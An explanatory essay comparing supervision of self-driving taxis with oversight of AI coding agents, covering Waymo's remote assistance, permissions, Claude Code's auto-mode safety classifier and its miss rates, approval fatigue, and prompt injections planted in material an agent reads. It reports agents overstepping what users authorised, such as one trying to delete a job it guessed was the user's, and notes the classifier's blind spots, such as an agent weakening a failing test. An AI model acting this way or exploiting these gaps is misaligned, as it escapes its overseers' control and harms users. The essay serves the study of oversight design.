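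The volunteers all said their commute had become less stressful and tiring, and one woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But they did not pay attention as they had promised. With the car going 65 mph, one volunteer turned around to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

Google's project later became the company Waymo, which showed reporters some of its videos in 2017. The people in them napped, put on makeup and used their phones at up to 56 mph, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017). Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said it was hard for such drivers to take over because "they have lost contextual awareness". A couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that need no human intervention. Dave dates the filmed tests to 2013, so the two accounts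 may describe different rounds of testing.

Neither account reports how many people took part or how often they looked away, and neither compares them with people driving manually, so the tests can't show how common inattention was. But a warning, a signed promise and a camera were not enough to keep every driver attentive.

The company had other motives too. It wanted to serve people who cannot drive, and it told this story while other carmakers were selling supervised systems. But the decision also meant giving up what Krafcik said had looked like a quick way to get a product on the market.

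### What a car without a supervisor needs

A car with no supervising driver must stay within conditions it can handle, stop safely when it can't continue, and get help when it needs it. The permitted conditions are called the operational design domain. In 2017, Dave reported that Waymo's pilot service around Phoenix covered only well-mapped roads where the company had tested extensively. Expanding the domain also involves regulators. Waymo asked a California commission in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to approve an updated passenger safety plan in connection with its larger domain.

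The car's fallback is a safe stop, which Waymo (2020) calls a "minimal risk condition." A car that stops in a traffic lane may create a new hazard. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4.

Remote assistants help mostly by answering questions. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car approaching a construction site with unusually arranged cones sends a question about which lane they close. A remote assistant can watch and rewind live video from the car and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can answer or suggest a path, but the car keeps control and can reject the advice.

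Waymo's assistants don't watch cars continuously. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. This avoids the vigilance decrement because an assistant has a specific question to answer. However, the car must detect that it needs help. If it gets a situation wrong without detecting any uncertainty, no assistant will be watching to notice the error.

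A person who is asked for help can also answer wrongly. In January 2026, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The San Francisco power cut showed that human assistance can be overwhelmed when many cars request it at once. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm the decision, and these requests created a backlog. The local transport authority, SFCTA, reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding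 to two fires.

Some invented request rates show how quickly this can happen. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. They can keep up if each of 3,000 cars sends one request every half-hour, because only 100 arrive a minute. If each car sends one every ten minutes, 300 arrive a minute and the queue grows by 160 a minute. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would send fewer requests. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

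### Whether agents have equivalents

An agent's permissions are most like a taxi's operating limits. A company that wants an agent to write a weekly sales report can start by giving it no access, then add permission to read the sales records and write to one folder. The company can also run the agent in an isolated environment with no internet connection and have an employee send the report. The agent may still get the figures wrong, but it can't delete the records or email a customer.

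Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't show that it does the job well. Waymo can test its cars on the streets they will use, whereas a general-purpose agent may get a task nobody has tried before. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can't list every sequence of actions such an agent might take, so testing in advance can't cover them all. An agent that repeats one narrow task is more like Waymo's cars, because developers can more easily test it on the work it will do.

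Narrow limits also make an agent less useful. If next week's sales report needs current exchange rates, the agent can't look them up until someone changes its access. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Users often loosen the controls to avoid such interruptions. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. A looser limit that users keep may protect them better than a strict one they switch off.

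Stopping safely is usually easier for an agent than for a car, since most unfinished work can wait. If something is unclear, the agent can also stop, save its work, explain what it needs to know, offer possible answers and resume when the person replies.

But an agent may not recognize that it should ask. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found several jobs running on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. A short question would have settled which job the user meant, but the agent acted on its guess.

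Answering an agent's question can also take more work than answering a car's. Waymo's assistant can often see the cones or the bus on video, while a programmer may have to read an hour of an agent's work to understand its question. And if a shared service fails, all of a company's agents may ask for help at the same time, as the taxis did.

### Automated checks in place of routine approvals

Claude Code's auto mode comes closest to letting an agent work without a supervisor. Anthropic introduced it in 2026, when users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. It sorts actions by how much harm they could do.

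In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check, because these actions can't change anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the programmer can review the edits later with version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode also sets aside any user rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, since such a rule would bypass the classifier.

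The classifier is a Claude model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then compares the proposed action with more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and skipping a review. It then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorized the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

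The classifier's input excludes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get something approved. It also excludes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those results and flags suspicious text to the agent.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision to save time, erring on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it processes the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. When it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

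The table gives Anthropic's error rates for the quick check alone and for the full process.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full process | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. The second look reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but the classifier then misses more dangerous ones. Driver monitoring has the same trade-off between false alarms and missed lapses.

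These are the developer's own figures, and the 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history.

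### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic later compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

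This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which approval rates alone can't provide. But it probably exaggerates how badly professionals do on their own projects, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic commissioned the study and also sells the product that did well in it.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%). Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

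A Claude model that checks a Claude agent may have more in common with it than a person does. If both learned to misread the same kind of instruction, the checker will approve the mistake. Two checks that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss about 3% if their errors were independent, but still 17% if they failed on the same actions. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker removes one way an error could spread, but it can't remove misconceptions both models already have. Anthropic published a comparison with OpenAI's Codex in which hostile instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex's automated review and never against auto mode. But that test compared whole products and did not pair a Claude agent with another developer's checker, so it doesn't show how large the problem of shared errors is.

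Outside testers can find some of these weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that it had not just learned to recognize particular examples.

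Evidence from actual use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the work is correct. Its classifier never examines edits to files inside the project, so it would miss an agent weakening a failing test until it passes. Someone still has to review the result. Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and at launch it advised running auto mode in isolated environments.

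### Asking for fewer decisions

A company can also require human approval only for actions that matter. It lets the agent freely take actions that are harmless or easy to undo, and forbids a few others outright, such as sending passwords to an outside service. A person approves the rest, such as a payment or a change to a live database. If an agent makes 300 requests a day and ten need approval, reviewing those ten at three minutes each takes half an hour, while reviewing all 300 would take 15 hours.

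Actions are hard to sort beforehand because the same command can be routine in one place and harmful in another. Uploading code to a team's private repository is ordinary work, but uploading it to a public one may reveal company secrets. A rule that considers only the type of command will either interrupt too often or allow the public upload.

Fewer prompts can also leave the supervisor less familiar with the work. Someone who approved every step, even carelessly, at least saw what the agent was doing. If the agent runs for two hours before asking its first question, the supervisor has to work out what it did in that time. Auto mode creates this situation when it prompts the user after the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions as dangerous, because the user may have seen none of those attempts.

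A 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, summarized by Cabrall and colleagues, suggests that keeping people partly involved in a task helps them respond when automation fails. People responded more slowly after a failure than when they had been working manually, but the delay was smaller when only part of the task had been automated.

Batch review lets the supervisor see all the changes in a finished piece of work together. Suppose an agent renames a function in 12 files but overlooks a thirteenth. Each of the 12 edits would look fine in a separate permission prompt, but someone reviewing the whole change might notice that the thirteenth file is missing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a second reviewer for consequential work.

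But a batch must be small enough to read, or the reviewer will skim it like the thirty-file change that ppb1701 described. Batch review also works only for actions that can wait.

Rotation also reduces supervision, by returning people to manual work for a while. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which operators who temporarily took back control were better at monitoring the automation afterwards than operators who never took it back. This is some of the best evidence that a change of task can improve detection, although it comes from a laboratory, not from people supervising agents.

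In a 1995 study, people switched between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder. Programmers would more likely alternate over longer periods, for example by writing every fifth feature without an agent or working unassisted one day a week. Mitchell and colleagues also propose sharing long or high-stakes tasks between several supervisors so that each can rest.

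An employer could make these changes on a schedule or only after a supervisor misses a planted error. A driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014) supports using a schedule. Drivers controlled the car better when the automation returned control at predictable intervals than when it returned control because they had been looking away. But those drivers had to steer immediately, while a programmer who returns to manual work can take a few minutes to get started.

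### Sharing, training and selection

Some designs keep the person doing the task while the machine helps. In a simulator study by Mulder and colleagues, drivers felt the automation as a gentle force on the steering wheel and had to keep steering themselves. They drove more safely and steered more smoothly. An agent that suggests the next few lines while a programmer writes is somewhat similar, but the programmer can't leave it to work alone, which is the main attraction of an agent.

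Cabrall and colleagues also discuss an idea from the designer Donald Norman: a car could control itself precisely while feeling loose and wobbly to the driver, who would then take more care. This would transfer badly to agents, because a supervisor needs to know where an agent really fails. An agent made to look as if it were struggling with easy work would draw the supervisor's attention to the wrong places.

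Rewards and training are easier to adapt. In one driving simulator, points that drivers could earn and spend encouraged them to cooperate with other road users. Cars already penalize inattentive drivers by locking them out of the automation. An employer could similarly reward supervisors for catching planted errors, though they might learn to look only for those.

Employers can improve supervision by choosing people who understand the work and have a reason to do it well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from having its work approved. Most users of coding agents do benefit, because they want the task they assigned finished and their manager may judge them by how much they complete. A separate reviewer has less reason to approve the work without checking it carefully, but knows less about what the user wanted.

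### Adding friction

Reducing routine prompts may leave time for a few deliberate interruptions that make people think, which Mitchell and colleagues call "strategic friction". A supervisor might record their own view before seeing the agent's answer, or choose whether to see it. At high-stakes moments, the interface might prompt the supervisor to state what evidence would change their mind, or which assumption their approval depends on.

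The gym billing task in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how recording one's own view could help. A programmer who first writes down that a charge and an equal refund should total zero can check the agent's program against that answer. Someone who runs the program first may accept whatever total appears. The method works only if the person thinks of refunds, so it would not catch every fault.

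Some evidence supports having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's decision. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. They also cite initial evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. But a person who relies less on an agent may reject good work as well as bad, so lower reliance doesn't prove that people detect more errors. To test this, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same work with planted errors, require one group to record its view first, and compare the errors caught and the good work rejected.

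Users' dislike of friction matters because most of them can avoid it. Claude Code users, for example, have written rules to skip prompts and chosen "don't ask again". Employers can make friction compulsory, but they also have a reason to remove it. Anthropic reports that business customers' staff who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. They may have been more productive anyway, but a manager who sees that figure is unlikely to ask for more interruptions.

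Friction also becomes less effective with repetition. A supervisor who is asked to name an assumption before each approval may answer thoughtfully the tenth time but retype their previous answer by the five-hundredth. Mandatory breaks may restore a tired supervisor's attention, but they will do less for one who has learned that prompts are nearly always harmless, because a break doesn't change that expectation.

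Giving people better context may achieve more and annoy them less. Anthropic improved its classifier partly by giving it information about whether a code repository was public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A permission prompt could show a person the same facts. A tired programmer is much more likely to notice the problem in "Upload to a public site" than in a long command with the address in the middle.
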